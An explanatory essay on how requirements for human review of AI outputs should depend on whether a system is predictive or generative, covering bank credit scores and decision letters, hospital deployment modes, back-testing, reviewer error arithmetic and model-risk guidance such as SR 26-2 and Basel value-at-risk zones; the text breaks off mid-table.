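# How human review requirements for AI systems should vary with system type and use

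## What human review and validation each do

Human review of an AI system means that a person examines its output and can change or reject it, before or after it takes effect. Hospitals, courts, banks and public agencies use human review, and some laws require it. In validation, the other main safeguard, an organisation tests whether a system performs well enough for its intended use, before first use and periodically afterwards. Organisations often use more of one to justify less of the other. How well that substitution works depends on the type of system and the purpose of the review.

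### A credit score and a letter

A bank might run two AI systems on the same loan application. One is a predictive system, which outputs a score or class for a fixed question. In this case it outputs a credit score, which estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay within a set period, such as two years. If the bank makes the loan, it later learns whether the borrower defaulted.

The other system drafts the letter that tells the applicant the decision and the reasons for it. It is a generative system, which means it produces open-ended output. Such systems usually use a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text). Hundreds of different letters would be acceptable, but a bad one might give the wrong reason, invent a figure or leave out how to complain. Nothing that happens later will show whether the letter was right, so somebody has to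 check it against the file.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for hospitals. Predictive AI estimates the risk of future events so that staff can prioritise the patients at highest risk. Generative AI extracts, summarises and communicates information. Generative systems that can also use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks are called agents.

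Whether an output can be checked against a reference answer depends more on the task than on the technology. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents searched patient records to answer questions such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent returned one of four verdicts: yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". An evaluator can compare such a verdict with a reference answer, much as a bank can compare a credit score with whether the borrower defaulted. The reference answer may be less reliable than a record of default, though. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, counted an output as correct when it matched labels assigned by human coders. It lists as a limitation that those labels are themselves judgements and may sometimes be wrong.

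### Four ways of running a system

Poursoltan and colleagues sort deployments by how the output affects the work and where the organisation's staff (not the patient or customer) stand.

| Configuration | What happens | Predictive example | Generative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deployment | The system runs on live cases and logs its outputs; decision-makers neither see them nor act on them | A model scores patients' risk of deterioration, unseen by clinicians | A system drafts replies to patients that no user sees |
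| In-the-loop | A person reviews each output and decides whether and how to use it | A clinician reviews a risk alert before treating | A clinician edits a draft note before using it |
| On-the-loop | The system acts first; staff review flagged or sampled cases afterwards | A model starts outreach under a protocol; staff check some cases later | A conversational system answers common questions; staff review selected conversations |
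| Automated | The system does the task at scale and passes on cases that meet set criteria | A model triggers a predefined, low-risk action | A system extracts billing data from charts and refers unresolved cases |

Escalation means passing a case to a person instead of completing it, and it provides most of the safety in the last two rows. Those two rows differ only slightly. Poursoltan and colleagues say that an organisation should settle its escalation criteria before it automates, possibly by first running the system for a period with a human on the loop, and that even after automation people should still handle the escalated cases and watch for harm.

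The same researchers warn that the configurations in the table are not necessarily successive stages, that greater automation is not inherently the goal, and that in-the-loop review may always be the right arrangement for many applications.

### Testing before and after launch

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, describes validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and limits. Validation generally takes place before a model is first used. If an urgent business need requires a bank to use the model sooner, the regulators suggest restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Validation includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened, for example through back-testing. The guidance covers the bank's score, but the regulators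 excluded generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, which leaves the bank to use its own judgement about the letter.

Back-testing compares past predictions with later outcomes. Suppose a bank checks 1,000 old loans, each of which its model had given a 5% chance of default. If the model is accurate, about 50 should have defaulted. Chance would typically move that count by about 7 either way (one standard deviation, √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9), so 90 defaults would be strong evidence that the model understates risk. With only 100 loans, the same 9% default rate would mean 9 defaults where the bank expected 5, and an accurate model would see 9 or more defaults about one time in sixteen.

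A back-test therefore needs enough cases, an outcome that becomes known, a stable task, and predictions that do not change the outcome.

The outcome is often less reliable than it looks. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) tested a tool that reads ultrasound images for a kidney obstruction, and defined obstruction by whether the patient went on to have surgery. The paper acknowledges that surgery depends on the patient's preferences and the surgeon's judgement as well as on the kidney. This outcome is also unstable, because it shifts when clinical guidelines change. Generative systems can be unstable too, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name. *Beyond accuracy* repeated some runs about five months later without fixing the model version, so it could not separate the effect of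 different settings from the effect of time.

The last condition fails whenever the system's warnings help staff prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff respond in time to save 30 of them. The records then show 10 deteriorations among 100 flags, and a back-test that ignores the staff's response would count the 30 prevented cases as false alarms. Poursoltan and colleagues call this a feedback loop, and point out that a fall in measured performance may come from the intervention rather than from decay in the model.

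Silent deployment avoids the loop because nobody acts on the output. Joshi, Urteaga, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, recommend it for measuring how a model behaves under real conditions without affecting care. It also exposes practical faults that do not show up in old data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) lists inputs that fail to arrive, slow responses and an unworkable number of alerts. A silent run cannot show whether clinicians treat patients better when they see the score. Showing that requires comparing care with and without the system, ideally in a randomised trial.

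Silent trials of medical AI are run inconsistently. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported statistical measures of accuracy, but far fewer reported checking outputs against the clinical facts on site. No formal guidelines existed for running such a trial.

In a prospective readiness test, the organisation sets its criteria in advance, runs the system on new, live cases, and uses the result to decide whether it may use the system or reduce review. Chatrath and colleagues' READY procedure comes close to this, although they tested it on old records. They choose a reliability target, find the rule that meets it while sending the fewest cases to a human, freeze that rule, and then check it on cases they had held back. Two agents that were right 72.8% and 72.5% of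 the time on their own needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases respectively to reach the same 76% target. The amount of review differed despite similar accuracy because it also depends on how well the rule can identify an agent's wrong answers. A 76% target still allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong.

How strictly a target pass rate is tested matters as much as the target itself. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a protocol that lets outputs skip clinician review only if the lower confidence bound on their pass rate, not just the observed rate, meets the target. At one-sided 95% confidence, that bound is about 90% for 95 correct outputs out of 100 and about 94% for 950 out of 1,000. If the cheaper checks fail the test, every case goes to a clinician.

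Error monitoring means continuing to measure a system's errors after launch, through outcomes, audits, samples or incident reports. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025), a credit-risk conference abstract, makes monitoring the primary control for language models, arguing that they produce novel content every time and that testing beforehand cannot cover it. This argument is based on how the models work, and it doesn't show how much a good test before launch can still rule out.

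### The rate and the single case

Validation estimates how often a system errs across many cases, while review tries to catch the error in a single case. If testing shows that 3% of a bank's letters to applicants give the wrong reason for its decision, the bank knows roughly how many applicants it will mislead next month, but not which ones. A reviewer who checks a letter against the applicant's file might catch the error.

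A reviewer is much less able to check a score. If a borrower with a 5% risk of default then defaults, that doesn't prove the model wrong, since one in twenty such borrowers should default. A loan officer can't see an error by looking at the 5% when the loan is decided, because errors in probabilities show up across many cases. The officer can, however, spot a mistyped income or a fact that the model never received. In a medical example from *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a system estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. A physician who knows this should adjust the estimate.

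So there is some reason to rely on testing for systems that produce scores and on human reading for systems that produce text, but this is only a presumption. A reviewer can read a letter and miss an invented figure, particularly under automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the system errs, the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects), and the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse).

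Human review therefore needs testing too. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats review as one more control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evidence. *Beyond accuracy* adds that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. A reviewer cannot catch a wrong answer if the routing rule releases it without review.

### What the reviewer is for

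Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a policymaker might put a human in the loop, and criticize policymakers for rarely stating which one they intend. Some of the nine, such as preserving jobs or showing that some action has been taken, have little to do with the quality of decisions. A reviewer may also be there to take the blame for a system they had no real power to correct. The purposes that matter most for deciding how much review a system needs are reducing errors, giving the person affected a fair hearing, and providing information for monitoring.

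Michigan's unemployment agency shows why accuracy and a chance to respond are separate concerns. Its MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began to seize wages and tax refunds when they did not answer. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of its findings wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The comparison is rough because the cases that people reviewed may have differed from the rest. If the reviewers caused the gap, they removed about half of the errors but still left an indefensible number. A more accurate MIDAS would still have taken money from people who had never had a chance to answer.

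A hearing means that the person learns the reasons for the decision, can give their own account, and can reach someone with the power to change the result. Even a very low error rate does not provide this, and neither does a reviewer who approves a file without hearing from the person it concerns. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 empirical study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though how the decision-maker had gathered the data mattered far more to them.

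For generative systems, monitoring may be the hardest purpose to replace, though it is not on the list of nine. A clinician's corrections to a draft are evidence about the system. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting edits, rejections and review times, but they caution that light editing may mean either that the drafts are accurate or that nobody is reading them closely. They cite a study of language models that extracted hospital quality measures, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the models and the human abstractors. Someone therefore has to adjudicate the disagreements before anyone counts them as AI errors.

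The amount of review needed also depends on its purpose. Review meant to catch errors is needed wherever errors are likely and reviewers can see them. Everyone harmed by a decision is owed a hearing. Monitoring can use a random sample. For example, if competent readers find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen letters, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its letters contain one.

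### Monitoring the two kinds of system

The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) compares monitoring for the two kinds of system in two tables. Both kinds need continuing checks because either can treat some groups of people worse than others or lose accuracy as the data around it change. Monitoring for both also covers user feedback, regulatory compliance and wider social effects. For generative systems in particular, the Academy advises validation on the local population and with the local software.

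Monitoring differs first in what staff can measure. For a predictive system, they compute accuracy, precision (the share of flagged cases that were real) and recall (the share of real cases that the system flagged), and compare them with earlier values. They test for bias by comparing results between groups. The Academy calls monitoring predictive systems more straightforward, which is fair as long as the predictions don't affect the outcomes. A deployed risk model's predictions do affect them, through the feedback loop described above.

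For a generative system, the Academy lists coherence, relevance and "hallucinations", which are statements the system has made up. Bias may appear in tone or framing, which a comparison of error rates between groups would not detect. Quality may also decline subtly, in ways that users notice before any statistic changes. Most of these checks involve reading the output. Poursoltan and colleagues accept that a second language model can supplement structured human review of the text. A bank that stops reviewing its letters before sending them will still need people to read some of them afterwards.

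## When a reviewer adds value: the positions and the arithmetic

A short formula shows how human review changes the number of errors. Let p be the system's error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate and f the false override rate. After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

error rate after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Review therefore reduces errors only if p·d > (1 − p)·f.

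Suppose a system gets 10% of its outputs wrong. Its reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong outputs but makes 2% of the right ones wrong. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer fixes 60 of the 100 errors, leaves 40 and adds 18 new ones (2% of 900). The error rate falls from 10% to 5.8%.

Now suppose the developer improves the system until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, and the reviewer, who rarely sees an error any more, corrects only 30% of the errors. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer fixes 3 of the 10 errors and introduces about 20 new ones. The error rate rises to 2.68%, so the organisation would have done better with no review. Even a reviewer who caught every error would leave 1.98% of outputs wrong by spoiling good ones.

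Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives a break-even error rate of f/(d + f). If the system errs less often than that, review adds more errors than it removes.

| Reviewer corrects | Spoils 1% of right outputs | Spoils 2% | Spoils 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of errors | 3.2% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| 60% of errors | 1.6% | 3.2% | 7.7% |
| 90% of errors | 1.1% | 2.2% | 5.3% |

The formula applies only to outputs that somebody can call right or wrong. A bank can use it for its letters if it defines what counts as a wrong letter. A credit score is a probability, so the bank has to apply the formula to the lending decision based on the score.

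Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If a correction prevents harm H, a wrong override causes harm K, and each review costs c, then review is worthwhile when p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·K + c. Suppose that in the 1% system an uncorrected error costs $2,000, a wrong override $50 and a review $3. For each output, review prevents $6 of harm on average, causes about $1 of harm and costs $3. The organisation gains about $2 per output, even though it now makes nearly three times as many errors. If an uncorrected error costs only $1,000, the organisation loses about $1 per output.

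### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

Validation gives an estimate of p. To estimate d, an organisation can take outputs it knows are right, plant an error in some of them, and mix them all, unmarked, into the reviewer's normal queue. The share of planted errors that the reviewer corrects estimates d, and the share of unaltered outputs that the reviewer makes worse estimates f. Someone has to remove the planted cases before they take effect. A reviewer who corrects 30 of 50 planted errors has an estimated detection rate of 60%, with a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. Estimating f takes more cases, since a reviewer with an f of 2% would spoil only one output in 50.

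This test can flatter the reviewer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, works out why for software security, using a model that engineers first developed for redundant programs. Let b(x) be the probability that the system errs on case x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses an error there. If the two are independent within any given case, the share of outputs that are wrong and get past the checker is

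E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all cases. The covariance is positive when the system tends to err on the same cases in which the checker tends to miss errors. Errors planted at random measure only the average miss rate, E[t].

Ghanem therefore proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Suppose the reviewer in the first example misses 40% of planted errors but 60% of the system's own, a ratio of 1.5. The real detection rate is then 40%, and the error rate after review is 7.8%, well above the 5.8% estimated from planted errors. To find the miss rate on real errors, experts would have to re-examine a sample of what the reviewer passed. Ghanem also points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming their own view is no longer independent of it.

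### Reviewing every consequential output

One argument for reviewing every consequential output is that a low average error rate doesn't help the person who gets the wrong letter. For agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build them to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. Thorough testing of multi-step behaviour also costs more than most organisations can afford, so they conclude that someone has to assess an agent's actions while it is running.

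Most of their paper, though, is about how poorly people currently do this. Besides automation bias, they describe anchoring, in which people who see the machine's answer first are more likely to agree with it, and approval fatigue, in which users who must approve step after step stop paying attention to what they approve. They also apply to agents Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does by itself, the more its operator's skills decline, leaving the operator least prepared when it matters most. In the formula, d may fall as p falls.

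Some experiments support this. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which direct answers from AI systems were associated with greater reliance over time. People who had come to rely on such a system were worse at spotting even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

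Reviewers also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reads before it goes in.) By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

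The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Over the same period, the share that received automated review grew from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so this may not mean that a safeguard collapsed. Perhaps the human reviewers had been catching little that mattered, or the automated reviewers caught it instead. Reversals may also be too coarse a measure. He and colleagues warn that reversals miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They did not measure a detection rate, which would settle the matter.

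Evidence from open-source software is also hard to interpret. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates of AI-assisted and other pull requests in repositories from 224 organisations, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor.

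Defenders of universal review can reply that organisations should improve the conditions in which reviewers work. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at strategic points, and organisations that use agents to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their professional skills in use. Spatola wants agencies to test whether reviewers still catch failures after repeated exposure, and to ensure they have time to look and can override the system in practice. Explanations help less reliably. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation was easier than doing the task unaided and when users had a real incentive to scrutinise the output.

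Review takes time, so an organisation that reviews everything has less time for each output. When a system makes few errors, reviewers spend most of their time on outputs that were already right, where a change can only do harm. This is a serious objection to reviewing everything such a system produces.

### Relying on validation once the system outperforms its reviewers

If a system makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers, their changes may do more harm than good. It might then be better to validate and monitor the system without changing its individual outputs. Dawes, Faust and Meehl made a similar argument about statistical prediction in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They held that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions to it, and so make more wrong changes than right ones.

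Language models have revived the argument. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a BMJ journal, starts from the finding that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of this kind that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. However, the model was one of several resources the physicians could use, so the trial measured the value of access to a model more than the value of checking its finished answers.

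Results for collaboration were more favorable in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also cites. Physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion, but physicians working with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern across 106 experiments, mostly on classifiers that predate current language models. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises how much the result depended on which of them was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI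 outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The AI's advantage over people was concentrated in decision tasks, and the two performed more alike on creation tasks. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though *AutoAnalysis* describes these comparisons as exploratory. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated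 process.

These figures are imperfect evidence about review because both meta-analyses cover many ways of working with AI, including some in which nobody checks a finished output. Both also compare the combination with whichever partner scored better in the experiment. Because the scores are noisy, choosing the better one biases the comparison slightly against the combination.

The evidence from clinicians is much thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies that compared human-only workflows with ones in which clinicians used language models.

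| Outcome | Studies pooled | Clinicians with a model, compared with human-only work |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or interpretive accuracy | 2 | 1.59 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 32.74) |
| Diagnosis and management score | 2 | 4.88 points higher (0.65 to 9.12) |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer (−4.18 to 4.97) |

The accuracy estimate is too imprecise to show whether accuracy rises or falls. The gain in the diagnosis and management score is statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues predict that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from about 32 points worse to 41 points better. Documentation quality improved with a model, yet factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the AI alone, people working with the AI did not always outperform it.

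Reviewers may improve a system's results even when the system outperforms them overall. The formula depends on d and f, and a person who makes more mistakes than the system can still correct some of its errors if the two err on different cases. Physicians in *RareLens* (2026) did much better with a rare-disease model than without it, though not as well as the model alone. The paper cites earlier studies in which collaboration helped most when people and model made complementary errors, when less experienced clinicians had reliable AI support, or when the model gathered and organised information for a clinician to review.

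Relying on validation also assumes that someone will notice when the system gets worse. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of work on clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after launch, but there was little mature evidence from systems in routine care, and thresholds for taking action were weakly standardised. A hospital should therefore check that its monitoring works before using it to replace human review.

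### Justifying the tool before adding a reviewer

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all before they choose between review and validation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. Green argues that a review requirement can then make matters worse, because it gives an agency false confidence in a flawed tool and lets both agency and vendor avoid responsibility for the harm. He would also require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would review and approve the full case before adoption.

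Doctors have made related complaints. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026), a Viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June, describes the human in the loop as "symbolic reassurance". It argues that clinicians work under constraints that prevent real scrutiny, and that a single supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. It calls for communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and for liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

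A reviewer can have reason to go along with an AI tool even when they trust their own judgement. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this pressure. A clinician judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and potentially harmful care. Rejecting it means documenting why there was no biopsy, and if the tool turns out to be right, the patient comes to harm.

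Still, a tool that passes Green's test will make mistakes, and someone will have to deal with them. Dropping the review requirement might also leave a bad tool in use with no check. Michigan's reviewed fraud findings were wrong less often than its automated ones. But they were still wrong so often that an agency required to justify the system beforehand might never have launched it. Green's proposal therefore makes more sense as a condition for relying on review than as a replacement for it. Institutions would also find it hard to meet, given how little El Arab and colleagues found about oversight that works in routine use.

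### Checking general-purpose AI by redoing its work

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that the usefulness of review depends on the kind of AI. With a narrow tool, such as one that scores the risk of reoffending, developers have measured its accuracy on a defined task. The officer reviewing the score adds information that the tool lacks and decides whether the score makes sense in context, but does not have to check the calculation.

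A general-purpose model that summarises a case file does analysis the officer would otherwise do. Relins and Birks conclude that an officer who already knows the right analysis doesn't need the summary, and that one who doesn't must repeat the work to check it. An organisation therefore can't have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of such models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them on specific policing tasks.

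This goes too far as a general rule, because checking can be much quicker than writing. If an officer needs 40 minutes to write a summary and 15 to check one against its sources, a draft saves time even with careful review. A bank employee can compare the reason in a letter with the reason on file without rewriting the letter.

The argument is stronger for omissions. A reviewer who traces every sentence of a summary to the file can still miss an omitted witness unless they read the whole file. Misleading emphasis is similarly hard to catch, because each statement may be true. A reviewer must therefore repeat more of the work when the serious errors are omissions than when they are visible in the text.

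Relins and Birks also want a model's assurance rules to apply even when an organisation packages it for one narrow task. This protects against a vendor calling a chatbot a narrow tool, but it understates how much the form of the output matters, since an organisation can still estimate p for a language model that returns only yes or no. They may also be too generous about narrow tools. A bail judge may know something the risk score leaves out, but that doesn't guarantee the judge's overrides improve on the score.

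### Sending people the doubtful or serious cases

Selective review concentrates people's effort on the outputs most likely to be wrong or to do serious harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that the system's uncertainty score flags 200 outputs, which include 35 of the errors. A reviewer who corrects 60% of errors but introduces errors into 2% of good outputs would fix 21 errors in that group and add about 3, leaving 32 overall. Reviewing all 1,000 would fix 30 errors and add 19, leaving 39. Selective review leaves fewer errors for a fifth of the work because the other 800 outputs have an error rate of 1.9%, below this reviewer's break-even rate of 3.2%.

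This depends entirely on how well the score finds the errors. If it did no better than chance, the 200 selected outputs would contain 10 errors, and review would leave about 48. The organisation also needs to check a random sample of the outputs it releases, to find errors that the system made with high confidence.

Criteria other than uncertainty can also determine when a person must be involved. Ghanem proposes five: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to adversaries. The 18 experts interviewed for *VITAL*, the framework for AI agents in drug development, agreed that oversight should increase with risk. They tied risk to an agent's autonomy, how reversible and transparent its actions are, and the consequences for patients. *VITAL* bases its risk rating on what an agent could do if its controls failed, and having a reviewer does not replace that assessment.

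Relins and Birks object that nobody can reliably tell in advance which uses are high-stakes. A summary of an incident report may look like routine administration until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. If every police officer drafts and summarises with AI, many small uses may also change what the whole force knows, even if no single output looks important enough to review. So an organisation that decides what to review based on the stakes has to trace where its outputs go, and revise its rules when people start using them for something new. That is hard, but an organisation that tries to review everything also chooses where to direct attention. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of changes received no human review.

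### A human decision as something owed

All five positions judge review largely by its results. A different argument holds that a human should make some decisions, such as imprisoning someone or removing a child from a family, whatever the error rates. On this view, a person facing such a decision is entitled to have someone recognise them as an individual and take responsibility for what happens to them. Crootof and colleagues list protecting dignity as one reason to put a human in the loop, and some laws now give people a right to human review.

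In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq found no general justification for such a right. He considered accuracy, the chance to participate and receive reasons, individual treatment and wider social effects, and concluded that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually serve people better. Human decision-makers can be careless or prejudiced, and people affected by a decision may understand a human's reasoning no better than a machine's.

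Huq's reply is strongest where the human would make more mistakes than the machine. If officials wrongly refuse 5% of applicants for a benefit and a machine wrongly refuses 2%, requiring officials to decide means 30 more wrongful refusals per thousand applicants. Some applicants, but not all, might accept that risk to have a human decide. An agency could let them choose, or let the machine grant applications and leave every refusal to an official. In either case, the official needs the time and authority to decide.

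## Bank models: back-testing in place of case-by-case review

Banks use statistical models to score borrowers, estimate trading losses and detect fraud, and they control these models mainly by testing them. Staff review some individual results, such as borderline loan applications, but they don't check every credit score. In the US, the main guidance on this testing is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, from 2011.

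### What SR 26-2 covers

The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. How thoroughly a bank should check a model depends on the model's materiality. Materiality combines the model's purpose with the bank's exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the output, measured for instance by the size of a loan portfolio. The bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for signs that it has become material. A model that helps decide billions of dollars of mortgages needs far more scrutiny.

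Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and choice of data, and the tests its developers ran. They might find that a bank built its score using data from branch customers but plans to use it for online applicants. They also carry out outcomes analysis, such as back-testing. The bank keeps monitoring the model to check whether changes in products, customers or markets have made it less reliable.

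The regulators also describe "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model throughout its life and get it changed where necessary. The experts need the knowledge to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. This is also human review, but of the model rather than individual cases. Fixing a bad assumption in the model can correct every score that depends on it, not just the one a loan officer would correct by spotting a mistyped income.

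SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) likewise says in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a letter to the banks it supervises, that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is therefore weak evidence of what banks do, though it is good evidence of what regulators consider sound practice.

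### Counting bad trading days

SR 26-2 leaves each bank to set its own performance thresholds. For trading losses, international capital rules supply one.

Suppose a bank's model puts a trading desk's 99% one-day loss limit, known as value at risk, at $10 million. The desk should then lose more than $10 million on only 1 day in 100. The limit changes as the desk's positions change. After 250 trading days, or about a year, the bank counts the breaches, which are the days when the loss exceeded that day's limit. If the model is sound, the bank should expect 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches.

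The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, sorted these counts into three zones in *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). Zero to four breaches is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red. The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. In the 1996 version, the regulator multiplied the bank's own risk estimate by 3 in the green zone, by progressively more in the yellow zone, and by 4 in the red zone. Later versions changed the multipliers but kept the zones.

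If breaches are independent from day to day, the chance of exactly k of them is C(250, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(250 − k), where q is the true chance of a breach on any one day. Adding up the terms gives the chance of landing in each zone:

| True chance of a breach each day | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
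| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A sound model therefore falls in the yellow zone about one year in nine. If losses exceed a model's limit twice as often as they should, the model still falls in the green zone 44% of the time.

A yellow result is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose that 80 of 100 models are sound and the other 20 have a true breach rate of 2%. About 19 would get a yellow result, and nearly 9 of those would be sound. The Basel Committee therefore expected banks and supervisors to investigate the breaches. The cause might be faulty data, a model that underestimates how much prices move, trading during the day that the model does not cover, or bad luck. People therefore exercise judgement after the breaches are counted, and they judge the model as a whole.

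The count also ignores the size and timing of breaches. A loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $200 million each count as one breach, and five breaches in a single week count the same as five spread over the year, although the cluster suggests that the limit was adjusted too slowly after a change in the market. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002), a study of six large US banks, found that the banks' limits tended to be too cautious on average, but that losses sometimes went far beyond them and those losses tended to come close together.

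### Testing a credit score on later borrowers

A trading desk knows its result by the evening, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Developers can partly get around this delay by testing a credit score on old loans they held back when building it, and on loans from a later period. Once the bank starts lending with the score, it checks the predictions against new borrowers' repayments.

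Validators look at two properties. One is whether the score ranks borrowers correctly, so that riskier scores go with more defaults. The other is calibration, which means that the predicted number of defaults matches the actual number. A score can pass on ranking and fail on calibration, as in this invented example:

| Score band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10,000 | 100 | 130 |
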